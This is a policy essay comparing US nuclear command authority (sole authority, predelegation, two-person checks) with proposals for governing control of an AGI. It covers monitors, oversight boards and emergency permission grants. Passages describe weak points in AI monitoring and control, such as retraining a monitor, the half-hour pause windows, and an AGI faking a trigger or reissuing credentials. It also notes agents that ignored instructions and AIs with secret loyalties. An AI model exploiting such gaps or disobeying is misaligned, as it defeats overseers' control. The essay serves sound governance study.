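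Reviewing logs afterwards can catch some of what class approval misses, because a reviewer can see that the same official made several requests that look innocent separately. Anthropic also says that its offline checks perform better than those that run while a user waits, because they can use more time and computing power. But offline checks cannot intervene right away in a particular case, and privacy rules and data retention limits restrict what they can examine. Late discovery may be good enough for a plot that takes months, but it is of little use against someone who has already copied the weights.

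Automated monitors can check every act without hundreds of thousands of reviewers. OpenAI's internal system inspects a model's activity at every token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern emerging. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it watches.

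The teams favor stopping by default, as a missile crew does when it sees an unauthorized command. But the missile timer delays the launch while other crews decide whether to object, whereas an AI agent might keep working while OpenAI's staff investigate. If both half-hour limits ran in full, one after the other, the agent could have an hour, which is a long time for a model skilled at breaking into computers.

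In the released version of Astra, the monitors stop suspicious tasks automatically, and OpenAI accepts that they will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In ChatGPT or Codex, the company's coding tool, the user may then be asked to review the action before it continues. This is a sensible check on a model that has gone beyond its instructions, because the user knows what he wanted. If the user is the one misusing the system, however, he would be approving his own request, so somebody else would have to decide.

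Under the Air Force's definition, a monitor would be a critical component. Anyone who could switch it off, or retrain it to ignore one user, could misuse the system alone, no matter how many approvals the other rules required. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defense against other models. If the same team trained both the AGI and its monitor, a shared flaw or secret loyalty could compromise both, just as one superior could sway all five approvers. A government could reduce this risk by having a separate organization train the monitor and requiring people from both organizations to approve any change to it.

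## Who gives the order

The two-person rules for American nuclear weapons apply to the people who carry out an order, but the president alone gives it. Under this policy, known as sole authority, the president needs nobody's advice or approval and can order a strike even if every adviser in the room objects (Knight-Boyle, 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). According to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, no one else has a formal veto, so the common belief that the secretary of defense must also agree is mistaken.

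### How the president came to decide alone

Truman had little to do with the order to bomb Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote it, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson approved it on July 25, 1945. Truman informally agreed to plans already under way, and Groves later called Truman's decision "one of noninterference". The Quebec Agreement of 1943 also required British consent before the United States used an atomic bomb against another country.

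On August 10, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves told General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. Marshall replied that it was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." Early that morning, Japan had offered to surrender, which probably influenced the timing. But Truman also told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

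For the next three years the president's control had no formal basis, and civilian custody of the bombs reduced the need for one. In early 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg expected the times and targets of atomic attacks to be chosen "at a very high level — probably by the President." In May 1948 Kenneth Royall, the army secretary, asked who could authorize an attack. He thought it might be the president, some other official, or the Joint Chiefs of Staff on their own initiative, and he wanted a clear answer so that nobody would lose time after a surprise attack. *NSC-30, United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, from The President and the Bomb, recounts that a State Department official suggested the decision had to lie with the president, the National Security Council and the Joint Chiefs.

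The formal answer came that September in NSC-30, the National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*. Most of the paper argues against deciding in advance whether to use atomic bombs, on the grounds that nobody could foresee the circumstances of a war and that a public debate might tempt the Soviet Union to attack. It leaves the decision to "the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required", but doesn't explain why one person should make it.

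Congress never passed a law giving only the president the power to order the use of nuclear weapons. A White House statement in November 1950 claimed that "by law" only the president could authorize the use of the bomb, but the Atomic Energy Act covered only custody. The argument that this power comes from the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief appeared later. In 1962, Kennedy told Denmark's foreign minister that there was no logical reason for the president to make the decision, and that "History had given him this power."

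Truman's main aim in keeping the decision with the president was to restrain the military. As Soviet forces grew, speed became the more important reason for presidential control. In early 1962 Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs for procedures that would let him start a nuclear strike "without prior staffing at the Pentagon", according to the National Security Archive (2025). Military planners had also classed enemy command centers, air defenses and missile bases as "time urgent" targets, and the National Security Archive (2019) traces the pressure to launch on warning of an attack to plans of this kind. Experts now estimate that a president who learned of incoming missiles would have less than ten minutes to choose a response.

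### What authentication checks

To order a strike, the president contacts a command center, probably the one in the Pentagon, and proves his identity with a code from a plastic card known as the "biscuit". The National Security Agency reportedly generates a new code every day. The command center can turn his order into a message to the forces in about a minute. The crews check the codes in the message against their own sealed cards.

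These checks show that the order came from the president and reached the crews through the proper channel. They do not test whether the order is wise or lawful, and the code would still work for a president who was drunk or badly misinformed. They can also fail on the always side, by blocking a legitimate order if the president has lost the card that holds the code. After a gunman shot Reagan in 1981, someone at the hospital threw away the clothes that held his card, and the FBI later found it in the trash. Clinton's card was reportedly missing for months.

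Lawyers review the prepared strike options, but a strike's legality also depends on the situation when the president orders it. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs, told Knight-Boyle that a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if it saved 170 million American ones. Someone would have to show that the strike would save that many, and the officers handling the order, who are not lawyers, would have to accept the argument.

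Officers would have more time to question an order if no attack was under way. General Robert Kehler, a former commander of American nuclear forces, said that if a president called unexpectedly to ask for a strike, the officers at the command center should tell him they needed more information. They would bring in other advisers and have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order. Kehler and Weaver both think it very unlikely that a president could start a nuclear war on a whim. But Weaver sees little protection against a president who behaves erratically during a war, when he could give a plausible military reason for almost any strike.

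### Did Schlesinger put a check on Nixon?

In the usual account of Nixon's last days in office in August 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger feared that the president was unstable and told military leaders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out any nuclear order. History News Network's *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History?* reports that most historians believe Schlesinger undermined the president's authority in some way like this, but the evidence is thin.

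The story became public within weeks. TIME describes a front-page *New York Times* report of August 25, 1974, in which a senior Pentagon official said Schlesinger had worried that Nixon or an aide might contact military units directly. *Reviving Strength Amidst Turbulence*, an official Department of Defense history, presents his effort to vet White House orders as fact and adds that he infuriated President Ford by telling reporters about it.

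History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media*, written after Schlesinger's death, rejects the story because he seems to have been its only source. The messages commanders received that week were routine calls for vigilance and loyalty to the new president. In interviews more than a decade later, senior officers dismissed or resented the idea that they needed such reminders.

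In 2022 the journalist Garrett Graff cited a new witness, a soldier who had served in a nuclear-armed unit in Bavaria. According to Axios' *First look* (2022), the soldier remembered an order, signed by Schlesinger, that no troops should deploy unless Kissinger had co-signed. The witness was anonymous and paraphrasing an order almost fifty years old, and his version did not mention nuclear weapons. The evidence therefore makes a fair case that Schlesinger tried to monitor military orders coming from the White House, but only a weak one that he restricted nuclear launches.

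If he did restrict them, his instructions had no legal force against an order from the president. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had no such force behind his request either when he asked officers in January 2021 to call him if Trump gave a nuclear order. Checks like these work only if officers put an adviser's request ahead of the president's order. Officers who do so might let a well-meaning adviser stop a reckless strike, but they might also let a mistaken or disloyal one stop a lawful response to an attack.

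### Adding a second official or Congress

Some reformers want a legal check on first use, a nuclear strike before the enemy has made one. In 2017 the political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman proposed that before any first use, the secretary of defense would have to certify that the order was genuine and the attorney general that it was lawful. The same year, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to forbid first use unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike.

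Neither proposal would prevent a quick response to a nuclear attack. But the 2017 bill exempted strikes ordered after the president determined that an enemy had launched, so he could still act on a false warning. Weaver says early warning is almost never completely certain. In 2018 a Hawaii state employee mistakenly sent the public a missile alert, and the state agency took 38 minutes to correct it by text message. The military's sensors had detected nothing, but a similar mistake during a war might be harder to dismiss.

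Defenders of sole authority object that a vote in Congress would warn the enemy and might come too late. They also argue that the president's freedom to use nuclear weapons first protects allies against an overwhelming conventional or biological attack, since an enemy might gamble that Congress would refuse if it had a vote. Reformers can reply that if a war is serious enough to justify a nuclear strike, Congress will probably have had time to debate it, and that its approval would make a threat more believable. But this reply is weaker if an invasion is sudden or an enemy is about to launch.

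The constitutional dispute is about how far Congress may limit the president as commander-in-chief. Defenders of presidential authority say the choice of weapons in a war belongs to the president. Reformers point out that the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and make rules for the armed forces, and that the first use of a nuclear weapon could turn a small war into a much larger one. No court has settled the question. The origins of sole authority help the reformers a little, because Congress decided in 1946 who would hold the bombs and Truman signed the law. But NSC-30 may have recognized a power the president already had, so its status as a directive does not prove that Congress can take that power away.

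A second official is also a weak check if the president can replace him. In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line obeyed, all in one evening. A similar refusal over a nuclear order might still give the cabinet or Congress a few hours to act.

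### A board that can say no to an AGI project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) supposes that the United States has brought AGI development under direct government control. She takes no position on whether it should. Under her design, an act of Congress would give a civilian-led board of technical experts the power to stop the project.

At several points in a model's development, the technical staff would have to bring the Board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that continuing is acceptably safe. She suggests four such checkpoints:

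1. before the main stage of training begins;
2. after that stage, before further training to improve or restrict the model;
3. before the project puts the model to work internally, for example on AI research;
4. before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

A supermajority of the Board would have to agree before the project could continue. If the staff could not make a good enough safety case, the project would stop, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks convincing safety cases for very advanced models may be impossible with current science, and she accepts that her rules would then delay AGI.

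One of her models for the Board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints its members, up to five, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three can belong to the same party. If the AGI Board copied this and needed four votes out of five, at least one would have to come from outside the largest party, but two vacancies would leave it unable to approve anything. She would also give the AGI Board more power than the nuclear board, whose recommendations the Department of Energy must answer but can reject.

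Stopping a training run would be much easier than continuing it. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and immediate danger could ask a designated colleague to pause the run. That colleague would have no contact with the model, so the model could not persuade them to let the run continue. The person who asked for the pause might have to justify it to internal monitors within an hour, and a credible concern would reach the Board and a senior executive-branch official within several more hours. The Board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order an immediate halt, but the order would have to go through the same colleague because the data centers would have no outside network connection.

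This is nearly the reverse of sole nuclear authority, since the president could halt the project alone but could not alone approve the training of a new model or give it wider permissions. Hastings-Woodhouse recognizes that a saboteur might fake a safety concern, and requires senior approval for longer pauses. If ministries and courts come to depend on the AGI, a president might also halt it to deprive his opponents of its help. A rule meant for a research project would then need to change, perhaps so that anyone could stop training but several people would have to agree before stopping a service that the rest of the government uses.

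For less urgent disagreements, she proposes a dissent channel modeled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors. There, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the complaint, and the employee can appeal. In her version, a representative could speak for the employee, who would remain anonymous, and contractors could use the channel too. She also wants stronger legal protection for whistleblowers, because someone worried about an AI system may be unable to prove the "substantial and specific danger" that the current law for contractors requires.

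Two teams would check the project from inside. An audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general, would test whether the safety measures worked and whether staff followed them. A risk team would estimate the probability of disaster at each checkpoint but would have no say in whether to accept that risk. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves that decision to others because people who want a project to continue may lower their estimates of the danger.

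Her Board would judge technical safety and, as far as possible, leave the strategic use of AI to the wider policy establishment. She admits that the two are hard to separate, since fear of a rival can affect how much risk the members accept. Once they had approved a system, they would have little say over the tasks a president gave it. She regards the dangers of concentrated power as serious but outside the scope of her paper. Her main provision against a power grab within the project is an emergency plan that might involve a shutdown or military intervention. The office writing that plan could be in the Defense Department, whose head answers to the president, so the plan would be of little help if the president led the power grab.

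### Who can order, refuse, watch and dismiss

The table compares her design to sole nuclear authority, the government project Aschenbrenner proposed in 2024, and the voluntary White House Accord of 2026.

| Arrangement | Who gives orders | Who can refuse | Who can see what happens | Who can dismiss those in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear weapons | The president | Nobody formally, though officers must refuse an unlawful order | The command center and any advisers who join the call | Congress can remove the president; the president can replace the defense secretary |
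| Hastings-Woodhouse's project | Project leaders and the executive branch | The Board, for training and wider permissions | The Board, named officials, auditors and risk monitors | Not specified |
| Aschenbrenner's project | A government chain of command | Not specified | Congress would be involved, but its access is not specified | Not specified, though he suggests Senate confirmation of leading officials |
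| Companies under the Accord | Company executives | No outside body | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Usually the company's board |

The last column matters because a person who can dismiss an official can get around that official's refusal. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another of Hastings-Woodhouse's models, without citing misconduct. If the president could dismiss members of an AGI Board at will, the board would offer little protection against him, even if the law required their approval. Fixed terms might help if the courts upheld them. Letting Congress choose some of the members would probably be safer, though that could raise its own constitutional problems.

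Allies running a joint AGI project would have to decide whether each country could veto an order or only expect to be consulted. Britain had a right of consent under the Quebec Agreement, but the collaboration behind it ended with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In 1952 the American government agreed that the use of British bases in an emergency would be a joint decision "in light of the circumstances prevailing at the time." A decade later, the United States and Britain told their NATO allies that they would consult them about nuclear use "if time permits". American presidents kept these exceptions so they could act without waiting for an ally. An ally that helped pay for an AGI would therefore be wise to ask for something harder to ignore than a promise, such as one of the signatures needed to copy or retrain it.

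### Is there time to ask anyone else?

Missile flight times might leave a president ten minutes to make a nuclear decision during an attack, which makes it hard to involve several people. Most decisions about who controls an AGI have no such deadline. Training a large model usually takes weeks or months, so a government can discuss the goals of the training beforehand. Adding someone to an access list can usually wait for the next meeting.

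The June 2026 export order is a mild test of this argument. Shutting down the two models took hours, but fully restoring access took more than two weeks, so even officials who thought the danger was urgent needed speed mainly for the shutdown. However, other companies' models remained available, and the delay might have done much more harm if the government had depended on those two.

In a race to build AGI, even a one-week review could seem too long. If each of Hastings-Woodhouse's four checkpoints took a week, they would add four weeks to a model's development. A project with a six-month lead would still be ahead, but one with a four-week lead could lose all of it. The officials who estimate the lead may also be wrong or have a reason to exaggerate rivals' progress. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress had made them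 less cautious. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a body separate from the AGI's builders to track foreign rivals, since the builders could use a frightening report to justify going faster.

AI could also speed up the work under review. If it made research 30 times faster, a project that kept working during a one-week review would do research that would previously have taken 210 days. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a hard limit on this speed-up so that people can keep up. The project could instead pause during the review, but that is harder to accept in a race.

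She also considers a more extreme possibility, which she calls speculative, in which an AI improves itself to far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. A board might then meet too late. This is a reason to let many people stop the system quickly, but it does little to justify letting one person expand its powers.

Cyberattacks are a better argument for fast approval, since pausing the AGI would not end a blackout. Urgent information can reach senior officials quickly. The American CRITIC system, which carries urgent intelligence to the president and other leaders, cut the usual delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. The target in current exercises is less than ten minutes. But board members would still have to understand the request and vote on it, perhaps in the middle of the night and with some of them out of contact.

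The president might therefore need the power to grant a narrow permission alone for a few hours, with the Board reviewing it afterwards. But if he alone could also declare the emergency, he could use this power to widen the AGI's permissions whenever the Board refused. It would be safer to require someone he could not dismiss to confirm that an attack was under way. Emergency access could also exclude retraining the system, copying its weights or changing the list of people who control it, since none of these is likely to be the fastest way to restore electricity.

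CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* warns that when one person has the power to launch, that person's main source of information gains enormous influence too. The same applies to decisions about AGI access. A president facing a cyberattack might rely on the AGI itself to explain what was happening and what access it needed. If the AGI was mistaken or had a secret loyalty, the president's approval would provide little protection. An independent team with its own instruments would be a useful second source, even without a veto.

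Some of the time pressure in nuclear war results from earlier choices. Land-based missiles in known locations give a president a reason to launch before an attack destroys them, whereas submarines at sea are much harder to find. A government that kept its newest AGI as its only defense against cyberattacks would face similar pressure to grant it permissions quickly. It could reduce that pressure by keeping an older system, already reviewed and limited to repair work, ready for emergencies.

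## Authority delegated in advance

If only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, an enemy can disable the whole arsenal by killing the president or cutting his communications. Wainstein and colleagues reproduce a 1960 estimate by a Pentagon research group that 35 Soviet missiles of the kind expected by the mid-1960s would have a better than 90 percent chance of destroying all 14 headquarters that controlled the nuclear forces. Most of the headquarters stood beside bases that the Soviet Union would probably attack anyway, so a strike on American forces would need only about 7 to 11 extra missiles to destroy the leadership as well.

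A president can avoid this by ordering retaliation as soon as sensors report an attack, but a false alarm could then start a war. In 1979 William Odom, a White House adviser, argued that the warning systems were "just not good enough" for that approach, as the National Security Archive recounts. The alternative is to arrange for someone else to act if the president cannot.

### Succession, devolution and predelegation

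By law, the presidency passes to the vice president, then to the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the members of the cabinet. Most of them work in Washington and could die in the same attack. In 1960 they had a number to call at the Pentagon's war room, where the senior officer on duty would have to judge when he had heard from the highest-ranking survivor. The research group warned that a mid-ranking officer might in effect choose the president. The new president might also know little about nuclear war, because the vice president was the only successor who received full briefings. According to President and the Bomb's *Presidential Succession and the Authority to Release Nuclear Weapons*, it is unclear who could order retaliation if every successor died.

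Under devolution, command passes down the military chain instead. The Joint Chiefs proposed a version of this in October 1960. If neither the president nor the vice president was available, the secretary of defense or his deputy would decide, then the chairman of the Joint Chiefs or the senior service chief. These officials would know the war plans, but Feaver and Geers doubt that civilian leaders would agree to give the military so much power automatically, or that the Supreme Court would necessarily allow it. They also describe a problem of "multiple presidents". If communications failed, returned and failed again, several people could each believe they were in command.

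Johnson seems to have assumed a mixture of the two systems. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) cites an aide's notes of a meeting in March 1964, according to which the power passed to Defense Secretary McNamara if the president and vice president were both unavailable. The country had no vice president at the time, and the Speaker was legally next in line.

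Predelegation gives chosen commanders limited authority in advance without transferring the presidency. Feaver and Geers prefer it to the other two because the president has already given a lawful order, can make its conditions as narrow as he likes, and can take back control when communications return. It also costs almost nothing compared with a communications network that could survive any attack.

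The Pentagon research group was more skeptical, for two reasons. In an all-out attack, the commanders holding the instructions would probably die too. In a smaller one, they might interpret events differently from the president, or follow instructions he would have wanted to change. The first objection became somewhat weaker after 1961, when the Air Force began building airborne and underground command posts designed to survive an attack. The second applies to any order written before the facts are known.

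### The instructions Eisenhower approved

In April 1956 Eisenhower authorized the use of nuclear weapons against air attacks on the United States. His authorization of May 22, 1957, also allowed their use against attacks from the sea, against attacks on American forces abroad, and in retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. It could not take effect until the State and Defense Departments had written detailed instructions, which Eisenhower did not approve until late 1959.

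*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) shows that Eisenhower spent much of that time tightening the wording. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

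The version for the bomber force, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, allowed the force's commander to act only when there was clearly no time for the president or his successor to decide. This authority ended as soon as the commander could reach either of them. He also had to make sure he did not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation".

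Writing precise conditions was difficult. In 1958, James Lay, secretary of the National Security Council, examined a draft that defined an attack as a major assault threatening the country or its major forces. Lay pointed out in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* that the draft also counted one submarine trying to slip into a major American port. The draft also let commanders assume that an unidentified attacker was Soviet or Chinese, although it might have come from a country in the Middle East. They could also strike attacking forces inside Soviet territory, which Lay thought might amount to retaliation under the name of defense.

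The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to identify every possible means of communication in advance and be ready to use it. He could assume that an attack on the United States had occurred only after establishing that communications were impossible. This made a total loss of communications evidence of war, which is reasonable only if nothing less than an attack could cut every channel at once. He also had to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets, an option he would not have had with missiles.

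McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, described four situations to President Johnson in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964).

| Situation | Must the commander try to reach the president? | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States from air or space | Not if the delay would prevent him from stopping it | Military targets in the air or at sea |
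| Imminent missile attack from the sea | Not if the delay would prevent him from stopping it | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack that has already hit the United States | Yes, with every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Yes, with every effort that does not endanger his command | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

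Commanders had the most freedom to use nuclear weapons that would explode high in the atmosphere or over the open sea. Bundy attributed this to Eisenhower's belief that the decision to use them was much less serious when they would hit only military forces.

### Furtherance and what came after

By 1964 the instructions had the code name Furtherance. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) records three changes that Defense Secretary Clark Clifford recommended on October 14, 1968. The existing orders required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked and the president was dead or missing. Clifford wanted commanders to strike only one of the two countries and to be able to limit their response, since the attack might be small or accidental. The second change was to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.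 The third split the instructions into two documents, one of which summarized agreements with foreign governments. Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the changes the next day.

Clifford's account is hard to reconcile with Bundy's summary, which mentions only the Soviet Union as a target of retaliation and rules out attacking it in response to an assault on American forces abroad. Bundy may have simplified, or Clifford may have been describing how the instructions worked together with the war plans. Much of the text is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell.

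According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior commanders had authority to launch nuclear weapons at some time between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. More people could have acquired it in an emergency, because the 1968 instructions let the four commanders with the largest nuclear responsibilities pass their personal authority to someone else if they were unavailable. In 1976 the government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of these arrangements.

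Nobody outside the government knows whether any predelegated authority remains. In 1998 the White House refused to comment, but unnamed sources told reporters that some elements still existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. In 2001 the Defense Department opposed releasing Eisenhower's instructions in full, apparently because some passages related to current war plans. Its objection is weak evidence that predelegation survives, since those passages might concern targets or procedures.

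The secrecy affected elections and oversight as well as enemies. During the 1964 campaign, Barry Goldwater spoke publicly about predelegation, and Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but the National Security Archive found that Johnson never corrected the record. In their classified 1975 history, Wainstein and colleagues wrote that if a president had given such instructions, it was "one of the best-kept secrets in government". They either did not know or could not say that three presidents had approved such instructions.

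### Why coded locks cannot restrain the commander

A predelegated commander needs the unlock codes and everything else that makes a launch order valid. Feaver and Geers conclude that he must therefore be able to make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone below him. A missile crew could verify his message correctly and still take part in an illegal attack. Coded locks on the weapons would stop a thief or a rebellious crew, but they would not stop a commander who has the codes.

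The main protection is then the integrity of a few people. Suppose each of seven commanders had a one in a thousand chance per year of misusing his authority. Over the 17 years from the end of 1959 to 1976, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.999^(7 × 17) ≈ 11 percent.

The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but it shows how a risk that seems negligible for one trusted officer grows with more officers and more time. Requiring two of the seven to agree would greatly reduce that risk, but the attack that killed the president might also keep them from reaching each other.

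An honest commander may also interpret his authority more broadly than the president does. General Curtis LeMay, head of the bomber force, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Soviets massing their aircraft for an attack, he would destroy the planes before they took off. Eisenhower's authorization covered only responses to an attack.

### Sealed letters and automatic sensors

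Britain's letters of last resort reduce one risk of predelegation because the submarine commander normally never learns what authority he has. Officials destroy the letter unread after the prime minister who wrote it leaves office. Feaver and Geers see this arrangement as a solution to the problem of how much to make public. An enemy knows that the letters exist, which supports deterrence, but cannot plan around instructions that only the prime minister has read. The secrecy also prevents colleagues from checking the letter for mistakes, such as an order to strike a country that had nothing to do with the attack.

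The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, to provide for retaliation if its sensors detected physical signs of a nuclear strike. Accounts differ on how much of the final decision it left to people. In principle, such a system can keep the means of launch locked until an attack. If the sensors are reliable, this is safer than giving a commander all the codes.

American experience gave little reason to trust systems for detecting attacks. In 1960 the Joint Chiefs suggested giving subordinate commanders equipment that would show when an attack had reached an agreed level, and the commanders would then carry out an agreed response. The Bomb Alarm System, then under construction, used three heat-sensitive detectors around each of 97 sites to report nuclear explosions. It had breakdowns and false alarms. In October 1960 a new missile-warning radar in Greenland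 reported echoes from the moon as a possible attack. Officers at two headquarters rejected the warning, partly because the radar could not determine where the supposed missiles would land.

### The extension to cyber operations

Feaver and Geers ask whether commanders who defend computer networks need similar authority. They find three features of nuclear war that also apply to attacks on networks. An attack can do its damage before a commander has collected any evidence or consulted the president. It may use a flaw that only the attacker knows. Political leaders may also not understand the technology well enough to decide quickly, so they might do better to agree beforehand on the results they want. Even a commander would be too slow against the fastest attacks, so some defenses would have to respond automatically.

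The case for predelegation is weaker for cyberattacks than for nuclear attacks. A missile's origin is usually clear, but hackers work through other people's computers, so a quick counterattack could hit an innocent country. Cyberattacks also do much less damage than a nuclear war, and the damage is often reversible, so leaders have less reason to accept the risks of predelegation.

Feaver and Geers also observe that most cyber operations move at human speed, in many steps that defenders can interrupt. This can be consistent with their point about speed, because an intruder may spend months getting into a network and then do the damage in seconds. Advance authority is most useful during those seconds.

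They recommend limiting delegated authority mainly to defense. Defenders should be free to block harmful traffic without knowing who sent it, but significant retaliation should require firmly identifying the attacker. To prevent grave harm, a commander might stop the malicious program on the attacking computer and leave its other work alone. The commander would try this before shutting the computer down, because it might also support a hospital. The military could then tell the computer's owner and the national police what it had done and why. They want the government to make the rules as public as security allows, and they warn that rules written today may soon be out of date.

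They also expected that cyber authority, like nuclear authority, would spread beyond defense. In August 2018 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, a classified directive that reportedly made it easier for the defense secretary to approve offensive cyber operations without a long review by other departments. That month Congress authorized military action in foreign networks to disrupt continuing cyberattack campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. These changes covered offensive operations, but they went less far than Eisenhower's instructions because they sped up decisions by leaders who were still in contact.

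### Standing instructions for an AGI

An AI agent working under standing instructions already uses authority given in advance. An official who tells it to keep a ministry's computers secure overnight does not approve each step, so the agent has to work out what the instruction covers.

Locks are more useful for restricting an AGI than they were for restricting nuclear commanders. A nuclear commander needed the means to issue a complete launch order, but a government can give an AGI a digital credential that works only on certain systems and expires after a set time. If the AGI ignored its instructions, as some AI agents have done, it would still have to break into any other system. The protection fails if the AGI or its operators can issue new credentials or set back the clock that makes the old ones expire.

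The table sets out what such a grant should state, using the example of an AGI that defends the power grid when national leaders are out of contact.

| Term | What the grant should settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which acts, on which systems, by which copies of the AGI | Disconnect infected computers and restore backups at 30 listed utilities, with no action outside their networks |
| Trigger | What shows that there is an emergency and that nobody entitled to decide is available | Two separately run monitoring systems detect an attack, and five named officials fail to answer on three channels for ten minutes |
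| Expiry | When the emergency authority ends, and when the grant itself lapses | After six hours or on first contact, whichever comes sooner; the grant lapses after a year unless officials renew it |
| Recall | Who can withdraw the authority, and what happens to unfinished work | Any one of the five officials; the AGI makes safe whatever it has half finished, then stops |
| Report | What the AGI must record, and who reads it | Every act, in a log that the AGI cannot alter; an oversight board reads it within a day |

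Suppose that at 2:00 a.m. malicious code begins opening circuit breakers, and the attackers have also cut the lines to the five officials. The AGI's everyday permissions allow it to block harmful traffic immediately, but not to enter the utilities' control systems. By 2:10 nobody has answered. A separate program confirms both parts of the trigger and releases the credential, which lets the AGI start disconnecting infected computers and restoring clean copies of their software.

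At 3:30 the AGI traces part of the attack to a server in a foreign hospital. Disabling the server might end the attack sooner, but the grant doesn't cover that, so the AGI blocks the server's traffic and records its address. At 4:15 one of the officials answers by satellite phone. The emergency authority ends, and she reads the log and decides what the AGI may do next.

More of the grid could fail during the ten-minute wait. The government could remove the wait for acts that engineers can easily reverse, such as disconnecting one computer, and keep it for shutting down a substation. Eisenhower similarly gave commanders more freedom where a mistake would do less harm.

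The trigger is the easiest part to get wrong. If each of the three channels is down 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three will be down in one check out of a million, or about once in 19 years with a check every ten minutes. But one damaged cable could cut all three, and an enemy or a disloyal official might cut them deliberately to give the AGI emergency powers. Silence alone should therefore never activate those powers. The equipment that tests the channels also has to be outside the AGI's control, because a faulty or secretly loyal AGI could otherwise falsely report that nobody had answered.

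The problem of "multiple presidents" could return if an attack split the network. Copies of the AGI in two data centers might send contradictory commands to the same substation, each acting as if it were in charge. The grant could prevent this by assigning each utility to one copy in advance. The AGI might also hand tasks to other agents. Eisenhower did not want his commanders to pass their authority down without specific approval. An equivalent rule would give those agents no more authority than the AGI had, and end their authority when the AGI's ended.

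The yearly renewal is meant to catch errors like the one in Furtherance, which until Clifford's review could have sent missiles to an uninvolved country. Officials would write and renew the grant in quiet times, so they could require several people to approve it, even though nobody might be available during the emergency. They could publish the grant's existence and limits but keep the exact trigger secret, since an enemy who knew the trigger could try to fake it. Presidents are supposed to publish their delegations of authority in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, but they never did so for nuclear weapons. Congress would need the full text of an AGI grant to check whether its limits were real.

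## Human crews who can refuse, and AI systems that may not

Codes, locks and written grants of authority can establish that an order is genuine, but the people who receive it still have to decide whether to obey. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) notes that American service members must carry out valid orders promptly but also have a duty to disobey some unlawful ones, even from the president.

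### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training to launch nuclear missiles. Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?* recounts that he asked his instructor after class how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". He had assumed that some check kept one man from starting a nuclear war on a whim. Hering, whom the Air Force later discharged, told Radiolab (2017) that the course described elaborate checks at lower levels but left "a complete void or blackout" at the level where the order begins.

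A crew could not have answered his question from the order itself. The message contains a war plan, a time and some codes, and the crew has about two minutes to act on it. An order for a lawful retaliation could look the same as an order for an unprovoked attack.

The Air Force also had reasons to prefer crews who did not ask questions. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) describes a screening standard for "human reliability" that was supposed to weed out trainees who did. The article sharply criticizes this standard, though it does serve the "always" side of the dilemma, since an enemy who expects crews to hesitate has less to fear. But the same screening also removes the people most likely to refuse a criminal order.

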